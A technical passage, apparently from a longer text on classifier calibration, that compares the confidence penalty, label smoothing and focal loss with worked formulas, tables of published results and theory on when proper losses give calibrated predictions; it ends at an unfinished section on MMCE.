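The earlier cat photograph has logits of 8, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. With β = 1, the derivatives are +0.055, −0.053 and −0.002, so the next training step lowers the cat logit, raises the dog logit by nearly as much and hardly moves the fox logit. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gave +0.048, −0.015 and −0.033, so it raises the fox logit most. With β = 0.1, the derivative for cat is −0.011, so training keeps raising the cat logit even though the confidence is already 0.98.

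### Confidence at the minimum

On clean labels, setting the derivatives to zero gives a short formula. For a wrong class, qₖ is zero, and dividing by pₖ leaves

1 + β(ln pₖ + H) = 0

so ln pₖ = −H − 1/β. The right-hand side is the same for every wrong class, which means that they all have the same probability at the minimum, as they do under label smoothing. Call this probability r and the confidence in the correct class c. The entropy is then H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln r, and substituting it into the equation gives

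c(ln c − ln r) = 1/β

The difference ln c − ln r is the logit gap, so

confidence × logit gap = 1/β

The softmax also relates the confidence to the gap, c = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−gap)), and a short numerical search finds the gap and confidence that satisfy both equations. For 10 classes and β = 0.1, the gap is 10.0 and the confidence is 0.9996. For β = 1, the gap is 2.1 and the confidence is 0.48. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 falls between them, with a gap of 4.5 and a confidence of 0.91. The confidence penalty gives the same values at β = 0.244.

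That match holds only for 10 classes. As the number of classes K grows, the smoothed target barely changes, but the largest possible entropy, ln K, increases, so the same β lowers confidence further.

| Classes | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.244 | Penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.9996 | 0.910 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

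An engineer who moves from a 10-class problem to a 1,000-class one can therefore keep ε but probably has to choose β again.

When the labels are uncertain, the minimum satisfies ηₖ = pₖ[1 + β(ln pₖ + H)], where ηₖ is the true probability of class k. The penalised loss is therefore not proper either. For example, if there are two classes and the true probability of one is 0.7, the best prediction is 0.683 with β = 0.1, almost the same as the 0.68 that label smoothing gives with ε = 0.1. With the same settings, the two methods differ much more on a clean two-class label, where the best prediction is 0.99995 with the penalty and 0.95 with smoothing.

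### Two directions of the KL divergence

Pereyra and colleagues connected the two methods through the KL divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u. The entropy of p equals ln K − KL(p‖u), so subtracting βH(p) is the same as adding βKL(p‖u), apart from a constant. Label smoothing adds the divergence in the opposite order. Apart from constants and an overall scale, the two losses are

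label smoothing: CE(q, p) + β KL(u‖p), with β = ε/(1 − ε)

confidence penalty: CE(q, p) + β KL(p‖u)

The order of the arguments determines how much each class counts. KL(u‖p) weights every class equally, so it grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its own probability, and pₖ ln pₖ goes to zero as pₖ does. Its maximum is ln K, reached when one class has all the probability. Repeatedly doubling the example's logits shows the difference.

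| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence in cat | KL(u‖p), label smoothing | KL(p‖u), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| 16, 8, 0 | 0.9997 | 6.90 | 1.10 |

The smoothing term keeps growing in proportion to the logits, while the penalty has already reached its limit of ln 3 = 1.10.

Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a network classifying an image of a BMW. The network should give "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot". Label smoothing pushes the probability of "carrot" up towards ε/K, however absurd that label is. The confidence penalty also pulls the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, but the pull is weak once those probabilities are small, and it has almost no effect on a class whose probability is already close to zero.

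The drawback is that the penalty does little to correct a network that is already nearly certain. In the table's last row, the derivative for the cat logit is +0.066 under smoothing with ε = 0.1 but only +0.002 under the penalty with β = 1, even though the penalized loss is minimized at a much lower confidence.

### Annealing and the entropy threshold

In reinforcement learning, the entropy term is there to delay convergence. A classifier should converge quickly, and overfitting is a problem mainly near the end of training. Pereyra and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that starts weak and becomes stronger. One way is annealing, which here means raising β as training proceeds. Another is to penalise a prediction only when its entropy falls below a threshold Γ:

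L = CE(q, p) + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

Early in training, most predictions have high entropy, so the extra term is zero for them. It becomes positive for each example once the network is confident enough about that example. With 10 classes and Γ = 0.5, the penalty starts at a confidence of about 0.91 if the remaining probability is evenly spread. If β is also above 0.244, the loss on clean labels is minimized exactly at the threshold, so Γ rather than β determines the final confidence. Like the margin in margin-based smoothing, the threshold is meant to avoid penalizing moderately confident predictions.

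The 2017 paper prints these formulas with a minus sign before the threshold term and before the KL divergence. With that sign, both terms would reward confident predictions.

In early experiments, the threshold made training converge faster, but it adds a second setting to tune. Pereyra and colleagues usually got comparable results without it and used the plain penalty for most of their experiments.

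### The accuracy experiments of 2017

Pereyra and colleagues tested the penalty and label smoothing on six benchmarks covering images, text and speech. They kept the existing training settings and tuned only the strength of each method. Most of the comparison networks already used dropout. Lower is better in every row except translation.

| Benchmark | Measure | Comparison network | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | β values tried | Best β |
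|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 0.1 to 8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank (next word) | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 0.1 to 3 | 2.0 |
| English to German | BLEU | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.5 |
| TIMIT (speech) | Phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% | 0.125 to 8 | 1.0 |
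| Wall Street Journal (speech) | Word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% | not given | not given |

The penalty did best on the first three benchmarks, and label smoothing did best on the two speech tasks. Some of the gains are small. The MNIST figures have a margin of ±0.06 points, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips). With augmentation, neither the penalty nor dropout helped. In translation, the penalty raised BLEU from 21.2 to 22.5 in a network without dropout, but dropout alone reached 23.4, and adding the penalty did not improve that score.

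None of these experiments measured calibration. The closest evidence is a plot of predicted probabilities on MNIST validation images. With dropout, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, whereas both output penalties gave a smoother spread. The plot shows that the penalties lowered confidence, but not whether confidence matched accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per word, so the gain on Penn Treebank may come from better calibration, better prediction or both.

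The penalty strength that gives the best accuracy can be a bad choice for calibration. On MNIST, the best β for accuracy was 1.0, and with clean labels the loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.48. The network classified 98.8% of test images correctly, so if its confidence was anywhere near 0.48, it was severely underconfident, which the error rate does not measure.

Jimeno Yepes (2018) also chose β by accuracy in *Confidence penalty, annealing Gaussian noise and zoneout for biLSTM-CRF networks*, which used a simplified penalty for finding names of people and places in text. Of the values 0.1, 1 and 2, β = 1 gave the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections), but the gain was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

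### One family for both methods

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are the two ends of a continuous range. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, constructed this range by mixing the uniform distribution with the prediction and comparing entropies:

J_α(u‖p) = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

The numerator of J_α(u‖p) is the entropy of a mixture of u and p minus the weighted average of their entropies. A mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than that average, so the numerator is zero only when the prediction p is uniform. The training loss is CE(q, p) + βJ_α(u‖p), with α between 0 and 1. J_α becomes KL(p‖u) as α approaches 0, which gives the confidence penalty, and KL(u‖p) as α approaches 1, which gives label smoothing.

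Meister and colleagues proved that the divergence J_α stays finite for every α below 1, even if some classes have zero probability. It is unbounded only at α = 1, which corresponds to label smoothing. For logits of 16, 8 and 0, the divergence at α = 0.5 is 1.27, much closer to the confidence penalty's 1.10 than to label smoothing's 6.90. They regard an unbounded divergence as a flaw in language generation, because a model should be able to rule out ungrammatical words.

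They then trained translation systems with many combinations of α and β. For the Transformer networks, these are the BLEU scores on the test sets, with the best β for each method in brackets:

| Task | No penalty | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Smoothing, tuned | Confidence penalty, tuned | Best α between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, large dataset | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 (0.35) | 31.6 (0.28) | 32.0 |
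| German to English, small dataset | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 (0.50) | 37.5 (0.76) | 37.5 |
| French to English | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 (0.69) | 37.4 (0.95) | 37.6 |
| Japanese to English | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 (0.96) | 15.9 (0.65) | 15.9 |

The tuned methods differ by at most 0.4 points, while label smoothing with the usual ε = 0.1 scores 0.3 to 1.0 points below tuned label smoothing. The tuned values correspond to an ε between 0.26 and 0.49, far above 0.1. The comparison also gives reason to doubt the 2017 translation result. Meister and colleagues point out that Pereyra and colleagues searched only coarsely, and two of the four best values of β for the penalty in the new comparison are close to or below the smallest one tried in 2017.

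The average entropy of the trained model predicted its BLEU score better than α did. As entropy increased, BLEU rose and then fell, following a similar curve for all values of α. Normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU and 0.05 between α and BLEU. Meister and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about label smoothing and that engineers might get better results by tuning for a target entropy.

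The choice of α still had some effect. With α near the label smoothing end of its range, performance started to decline at lower entropies, and a narrower range of β gave scores within 0.4 points of the best, which makes smoothing harder to tune. The two methods also treated unlikely words differently, as the theory predicts. Among models of nearly equal entropy, those trained with the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000), compared with 38% for those trained with smoothing.

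Meister and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign of better calibration, but they did not measure calibration error, and one of their results suggests that the model with the best BLEU score may not have the best probabilities. Random sampling, unlike beam search, draws each word according to its probability, so it depends on the whole distribution. In one set of convolutional networks, beam search scored highest at intermediate entropy, with a BLEU of 35.1 against 34.3 for the least entropic models. Random sampling from the same intermediate group scored only 11.3, against 26.0 for the least entropic group, because the extra entropy had moved a lot of probability onto bad words. Lowering the temperature during generation might fix this, but needing to do so would mean that the model's own probabilities were too spread out.

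### Measured effect on calibration

Fewer papers directly measure the confidence penalty's effect on ECE than measure label smoothing's, and those that do usually include the penalty as a comparison for a new method. The most detailed recent measurements are in *PENEX* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025), which proposes a loss derived from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. *PENEX* tuned each method's strength by NLL on validation data, which is a better criterion than accuracy for comparing calibration. The image classifiers were small convolutional networks trained without data augmentation, and the text classifier was a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 200 news articles.

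| Data | ECE, ordinary loss | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.2% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong training labels | 17.9% | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.7% | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 15.1% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| BBC News | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.0% |

The penalty reduced ECE in all four image settings, by between a sixth and a half, and accuracy rose slightly in each. But an ECE of 13% or 15% is still poor calibration, and choosing the penalty's strength by NLL did not remove the error. Label smoothing was a little better on the three image sets with correct labels.

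The order changed when some training labels were wrong. Kladny and colleagues tried five kinds of label error on CIFAR-10, including real mistakes by human annotators, and the penalty had a lower ECE than smoothing in all five. With the human mistakes, the ECE was 14.9% for the penalty and 17.9% for smoothing. Smoothing was more accurate in all five cases, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Its ECE may have been higher because wrong labels already reduce the model's confidence, so a fixed amount of smoothing reduces it too much on clear images, but the experiments do not test this.

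On BBC News, the penalty raised ECE from 3.2% to 5.0% while accuracy rose from 96.7% to 97.4% and NLL fell from 0.109 to 0.094. A classifier that is right 97% of the time has little overconfidence to remove, so the penalty may have made it underconfident. The lower NLL shows that its probabilities were still better overall.

Kladny and colleagues also trained larger networks at the default strengths, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The results follow the pattern of the clean-label formula.

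| Data and network | Classes | ECE, ordinary loss | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 4.2% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 16.3% | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1,000 | 20.0% | 15.9% | 16.1% |

With 10 classes, the penalty with β = 0.1 allows a confidence of 0.9996, and it changed almost nothing. Label smoothing has a target confidence of 0.91, and it more than doubled the ECE of a network that was 95% accurate. The penalty had a clear effect only with 1,000 classes. These results can't prove that the number of classes is the cause, because the three comparisons also used different combinations of data and network, and each figure comes from a single trained network. On CIFAR-100, the penalty also lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 54.9% and worsened NLL.

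An independent set of results is similarly mixed. Bahavan and colleagues reprint an earlier paper's figures for the penalty in the six settings where they tested *FedLAS*. ECE fell in four of them and rose in two. It fell most on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, from 5.9% to 3.0%, and changed by at most 1.3 points in the other five settings. Plain label smoothing had a lower ECE than the penalty in those five. One of the two increases, from 12.9% to 13.4% on CIFAR-100, may come from a copying error, because another method has exactly the same entries in that column.

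The two methods can be combined. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained networks on eight image tasks with smoothing (ε = 0.05), the penalty (β = 0.1) or both. They chose the strengths that gave the best average calibration on test data similar to the training data, and used the same strengths for every task, although the number of classes ranged from 2 to 345. The combination was more consistent than either method alone when the test data changed. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was similar for all the losses.

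## Focal loss, and why a biased loss can give calibrated predictions

Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the network already fits well. Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for object detection, where a network has to classify a great many candidate regions and most of them are easy background. If p_y is the probability of the labelled class, the loss is

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y

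With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues suggested γ = 2, with accuracy rather than calibration in mind.

### How the factor weakens the pull of fitted examples

The factor (1 − p_y)^γ also depends on the logits, so the derivative of the loss has two terms. For every logit, the result is the cross-entropy derivative multiplied by

g(p_y) = (1 − p_y)^γ − γp_y(1 − p_y)^(γ−1) ln p_y

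Cross-entropy pulls the labelled class's logit up with strength 1 − p_y, and focal loss with strength (1 − p_y)g(p_y). The table uses the logits from the earlier sections with γ = 2. In the first row, the network misclassifies a photograph of a fox.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Label | Probability of label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
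| 2, 1, 0 | fox | 0.090 | 2.41 | 1.99 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 2, 1, 0 | cat | 0.665 | 0.41 | 0.046 | 0.33 | 0.098 |
| 4, 2, 0 | cat | 0.867 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.13 | 0.0068 |
| 8, 4, 0 | cat | 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |

The misclassified fox's gradient is about a fifth larger than under cross-entropy, while the best-fitted cat's is about a thousand times smaller. On clean labels, focal loss is still lowest at a confidence of 1, so it has no finite optimal logit gap, unlike label smoothing and the confidence penalty. Confidence still approaches 1, but much more slowly than under cross-entropy. In a simplified two-class model where gradient descent acts directly on the logit gap, the gap eventually grows like ln t under cross-entropy and like (ln t)/(γ + 1) under focal loss, where t is training time. With γ = 2, the gap after long training is about a third as large.

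### The entropy bound and the result of 2020

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, turned this loss into a calibration method. Part of their explanation is a bound that connects it to the confidence penalty. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − p_y)^γ ≥ 1 − γp_y. Multiplying both sides by −ln p_y, which is never negative, gives

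L ≥ −ln p_y + γp_y ln p_y

The quantity −p_y ln p_y is one of the terms that add up to the entropy, and none of those terms is negative. It follows that

L ≥ CE(q, p) − γH(p)

The right-hand side is the confidence-penalty loss with β = γ. Focal loss is an upper bound on it, so a low focal loss guarantees a low penalised loss.

The bound is loose, though, and the two losses can have very different minima. With ten classes, clean labels and β = 1, the penalised loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.48, while focal loss with γ = 1 is lowest at 1. The bound suggests why focal loss might restrain confidence, but it doesn't determine how large the effect is.

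The experiments were more persuasive than the bound. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained with focal loss were already well calibrated when training ended, and that adding temperature scaling gave the best calibration then known while preserving accuracy. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) reports that the best temperature for such networks is often close to 1, which leaves little for temperature scaling to correct, compared with 1.5 to 3 for networks trained with cross-entropy.

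This success was puzzling because focal loss, like label smoothing and the confidence penalty, is not a proper loss, so even the prediction that minimizes its expected value is usually biased.

### One case under four losses

Komisarenko and Kull illustrate the size of the bias with a training set of 100 identical inputs, 80 positive and 20 negative. The network has to give all of them the same probability p of being positive, and only p = 0.80 is calibrated.

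Under cross-entropy, each positive example pulls the positive logit up with strength 1 − p, and each negative example pulls it down with strength p. The pulls balance when 80(1 − p) = 20p, which gives p = 0.80.

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and two classes changes the targets to 0.95 for the positive examples and 0.05 for the negative ones. Cross-entropy is lowest at the average target:

(80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.05)/100 = 0.77

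The confidence penalty adds a pull towards 0.5. If z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the gap between the positive and negative logits, the balance becomes

p + βp(1 − p)z = 0.80

With β = 0.1, the solution is p = 0.778. There, z is 1.26 and the second term on the left is 0.022.

Focal loss multiplies each pull by the factor g, so its balance is

80(1 − p)g(p) = 20p·g(1 − p)

At p = 0.80, the upward and downward pulls under cross-entropy are both 16. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the 80 positive examples pull up with a total strength of only 1.8, because the network already fits them fairly well, while the 20 negative examples pull down with a total strength of 18.5. The prediction therefore falls to p = 0.627, where both totals are 10.7.

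| Loss | Best prediction | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.778 | 1.26 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.627 | 0.52 |

All three modified losses give underconfident predictions, and focal loss's is by far the most underconfident. A network that minimized focal loss would be right 80% of the time on these inputs but only 63% confident. Larger values of γ move the prediction closer to 0.5 but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same.

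Focal loss also differs from label smoothing in that it lowers confidence mainly on ambiguous inputs. If all 100 inputs were positive, label smoothing would hold the prediction at 0.95, but focal loss would let it approach 1.

### A proper loss followed by a missing layer

The balance equation also works in reverse. Given a prediction p that minimises focal loss, it returns the true probability η. Writing out g and solving for η gives

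η = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^γ × [(1 − p) − γp ln p] / [p − γ(1 − p) ln(1 − p)])

For p = 0.627 and γ = 2, the formula returns 0.80. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, derived it for any number of classes to recover true probabilities from a network trained with focal loss. It has no parameters to fit and never changes the predicted class. In their tests on artificial data with three classes and known probabilities, networks trained with focal loss were underconfident. Temperature scaling corrected only part of the error, while the formula removed nearly all of it.

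Komisarenko and Kull used the same map to explain why focal loss can help. They proved that focal loss is equal to a proper loss applied to the mapped probability η instead of to p. Training with focal loss therefore gives the same loss and gradients as adding the map to the network as a fixed last layer and training with that proper loss. After training, however, users read off p, without the extra layer. The proper loss pushes η towards the frequencies in the training data, and since the map raises confidence in the two-class case, p is underconfident on those data.

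With two classes, the map is almost the same as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For γ = 2, the closest match multiplies the logit gap by about 2.68 (T = 0.373).

| Network output p | Focal map, γ = 2 | Temperature scaling, T = 0.373 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 0.70 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| 0.80 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Komisarenko and Kull found that the largest difference was below 0.001 and that 1/T is roughly linear in γ, with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. They also proved that the map always lies between temperature scaling with T = 1/(γ + 1) and temperature scaling with T = 1/(γ + 1 − ½ ln(γ + 1)). For γ = 2, these two temperatures are 0.33 and 0.41.

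They explain the good calibration by combining this with overfitting. A network trained with cross-entropy is roughly calibrated on its training data but overconfident on new data, where it typically needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5. Leaving out the focal map makes predictions underconfident. For the usual values of γ, the map resembles a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so the underconfidence from the loss and the overconfidence from overfitting roughly cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues had already suggested such a cancellation in 2020, but without the link to temperature scaling.

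The argument changes for networks that memorise their training labels. In the example, the 100 inputs were identical, so no network could fit all the labels. Real photographs are nearly all distinct, so a large network can push the probability of each label towards 1. The map leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so focal loss would cause no underconfidence if training continued forever. In practice, training stops while the logit gaps are still smaller than cross-entropy would have made them. In the simplified model above, they are smaller by a factor of γ + 1, which is also the factor by which the map multiplies very large gaps.

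### How well the two errors cancel

If the explanation is right, the temperature a network needs after training should fall as γ rises and drop below 1 when γ is too large. Komisarenko and Kull trained ResNet-50 networks on three image collections and fitted a temperature to each by minimizing NLL on held-out images. The values are averages over five runs.

| γ in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
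|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The temperature falls with γ in every column. Setting γ = 3, the value Mukhoti and colleagues recommended, made these networks slightly to clearly underconfident. The cross-entropy networks needed temperatures of only 1.3 to 1.6, not 2 to 2.5, so there was less overconfidence to cancel and γ = 1 was nearly enough.

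Raising γ has less effect on datasets with more classes. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 divides the temperature by 2.1 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 1.5 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). This agrees with the map, where the slope of 1/T against γ is 0.95 for two classes, 0.64 for three and 0.47 for four. With more than two classes, the map also no longer closely matches temperature scaling, and the two differ by up to 8 percentage points for large γ. Komisarenko and Kull therefore combined them into a two-parameter recalibration method, which had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for every network in their results. For the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100, for example, ECE fell from 3.0% to 2.1%.

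Experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues on CIFAR-10 support the cancellation more directly, because they varied the amount of overfitting. The γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they trained the 110-layer network on only a tenth of the images, the best γ rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets both make overfitting worse, and in both cases a stronger bias gave the lowest ECE. When they combined focal loss with label smoothing at ε = 0.1, ECE got worse as γ increased, as one would expect, since both methods bias confidence downward.

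The same study shows that there is often no overconfidence for focal loss to cancel. On SVHN, a larger collection of photographed house numbers, focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy, and applying the recovery map afterwards reversed much of the decline. On CIFAR-10, the map made calibration worse because it removed a bias that was offsetting the network's overconfidence. In additional tests, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss on most of 30 datasets. The favourable 2020 results came from very overconfident networks and don't carry over to every classifier.

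Excessive underconfidence is fairly easy to fix if it amounts to a wrong temperature. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies language models that train repeatedly on their own outputs, and finds that the excessive underconfidence from focal loss is mainly a temperature error. With an outdated temperature, the model trained with focal loss had an ECE of 0.147. A new temperature, chosen without labels, reduced it to 0.094, close to the 0.090 of standard training. Another approach is to change the loss, as in the dual focal loss that *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) describes, which includes the probability of the second most likely class in the weighting factor to reduce underconfidence.

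Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the minimiser of focal loss is always underconfident when its top probability is above 0.5, but can be overconfident at lower values when there are many classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, γ is 2, and the network gives 0.10 to the top class and equal shares to the rest. The recovery map turns 0.10 into 0.084, so the network is overconfident. This contradicts Komisarenko and Kull's statement that the map never lowers the top probability, whatever the number of classes. The explanation by cancellation is therefore safest for two classes, or for inputs on which one class has most of the probability.

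It also doesn't cover every reweighted loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) points out that inverse focal loss, whose factor (1 + p_y)^γ gives more weight to well-fitted examples, has also improved calibration in some settings. In the 80-of-100 case with γ = 1, this loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.89, so its bias adds to overconfidence. The 2021 paper that introduced inverse focal loss argued instead that focal loss suppresses information about which examples are difficult, leaving less for recalibration to use.

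### When a proper loss is enough

If the bias only serves to cancel overfitting, a proper loss should give calibrated predictions by itself when there is no overfitting. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a precise version of this for two classes. A network's predictions are close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the expected loss by much, even if the network hasn't found the true probabilities.

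A simple adjustment replaces each prediction p with p + h(p), where h is a function with a slope between −1 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any such adjustment achieves. To measure miscalibration, Błasiok and colleagues used the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins. It is the largest possible average of (y − p)h(p), where y is the outcome, 0 or 1, and h has the same limit on its slope and stays between −1 and 1. For every predictor,

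(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The proof of the left-hand inequality is short. Suppose that some h gives an average of b. Moving every prediction by b × h(p) changes the expected squared loss by −2b² plus the average of b²h(p)², which is at most b². The loss therefore falls by at least b². (If the move takes a prediction outside the range from 0 to 1, cutting it off at the limit only lowers the loss further.)

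In the 80-of-100 case, a prediction of 0.90 has a smooth calibration error of 0.10. Moving it to 0.80 lowers the expected squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16, so the gap is 0.01, the square of the error.

A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments that act on the logit and change it by at most 4. Temperature scaling with T above 1 is such an adjustment as long as the logits are not too large. If it substantially lowers a network's cross-entropy on new data, the network does not meet the condition.

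Minimising a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, where the logit must be a linear function of the input. Inputs from the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those from the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1, which no linear logit can reproduce. The best fit is badly calibrated, even though a logistic regression that always predicts 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. Adjusting the best fit's output would lower the loss, but the adjusted model would no longer be a logistic regression.

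Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can make a simple adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if the adjustment lowered the loss noticeably, engineers would already have added those layers or gradient descent would have found it. They present this as a heuristic, not a proof about real networks. The theorem also concerns the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can minimise directly.

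Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, analysed a finite training set instead of the population. They studied squared loss plus λ times the squared size of the model, the same type of penalty as weight decay. They assumed that a simple adjustment to any model in the family gives another model in the family, and that no model has a size above 1. An adjustment can then raise the penalty by at most λ, so it cannot lower the loss of the minimising model by more than λ, because the adjusted model would then have a lower objective. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √λ. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum, the bound is √(λ + the remaining error in the objective).

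A bound for new data also includes a sampling term, which shrinks as the training set grows, and six times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of models can fit random labels.

Closure is a strong assumption. Fujisawa and Futami worked with kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. For the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, closure holds when the input is a single number but fails when there are several inputs. It also fails for the popular Gaussian kernel. The result is therefore useful for recalibration, where the input is the finished model's score.

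They proved a second bound without the assumption, but it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples. With a million examples, a kernel whose values never exceed 1 and the most favourable λ, the bound that holds with 95% probability is still 0.38. It shows that the error approaches zero as the number of examples grows, but it is too loose to indicate much about the error's size in practice.

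The penalty strength λ also has to suit the data. In their experiments on artificial data, the error was high when λ was very small, because the model overfitted, and rose again when λ was too large. With cross-entropy and an extremely large λ, the model predicted the overall frequency of positives for every input. Such predictions are perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one input from another. Their results cover only two-class kernel models, not deep networks.

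An overfitted network can satisfy the condition of Błasiok and colleagues on its training data and violate it on new data. If it assigns every training label a probability close to 1, its confidence matches its training accuracy, and no adjustment can lower the training loss by much. On new data, a simple adjustment may lower the loss a great deal, as temperature scaling did for the logits of 8, 4 and 0 in the first section. The bound of Fujisawa and Futami doesn't rule this out, because a family that can fit random labels has a high Rademacher complexity, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

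Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the image networks of 2017 were overconfident and many later ones are not. The older networks were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly. Models trained for about one pass over a massive dataset have nearly the same loss on training data as on new data, so minimising the training loss comes close to minimising the loss on new data. Cross-entropy then produces little overconfidence for focal loss to offset, so focal loss is likely to make the model underconfident, as it did on SVHN.

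## Penalties that measure calibration error directly

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss restrain confidence without checking whether it is too high, so they can make an underconfident network worse. Another family of objectives estimates the calibration error during training and adds it to the loss:

L = CE(q, p) + λ × (estimated calibration error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Networks train on batches, small random groups of examples that each produce one update of the weights, so the estimate has to come from a single batch. If the predictions in the batch are right more often than their confidence implies, the penalty should raise confidence. If they are right less often, it should lower it.

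### Why ECE gives no useful gradient

Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights, but ECE jumps when a prediction crosses a bin boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0.75 and a batch has two predictions, a wrong one at confidence 0.76 and a right one at 0.74. They are in separate bins, so the ECE is (0.76 + 0.26)/2 = 0.51. If the first confidence falls to 0.74, both predictions share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE drops to 0.24. The derivative doesn't reflect this jump because it describes only changes too small to move a prediction into another bin. Within a bin, the derivative with respect to confidence is the same for every prediction, right or wrong.

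A second problem is that correctness is either 0 or 1 and stays constant until the predicted class changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The gradient can therefore reduce ECE only by adjusting confidence, not by correcting predictions.

Modern software will still compute a gradient for ECE. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) used ECE as a loss to fit a linear correction to a model's logits, and found that this loss destabilised training without extra regularisation.

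### MMCE: comparing pairs of predictions

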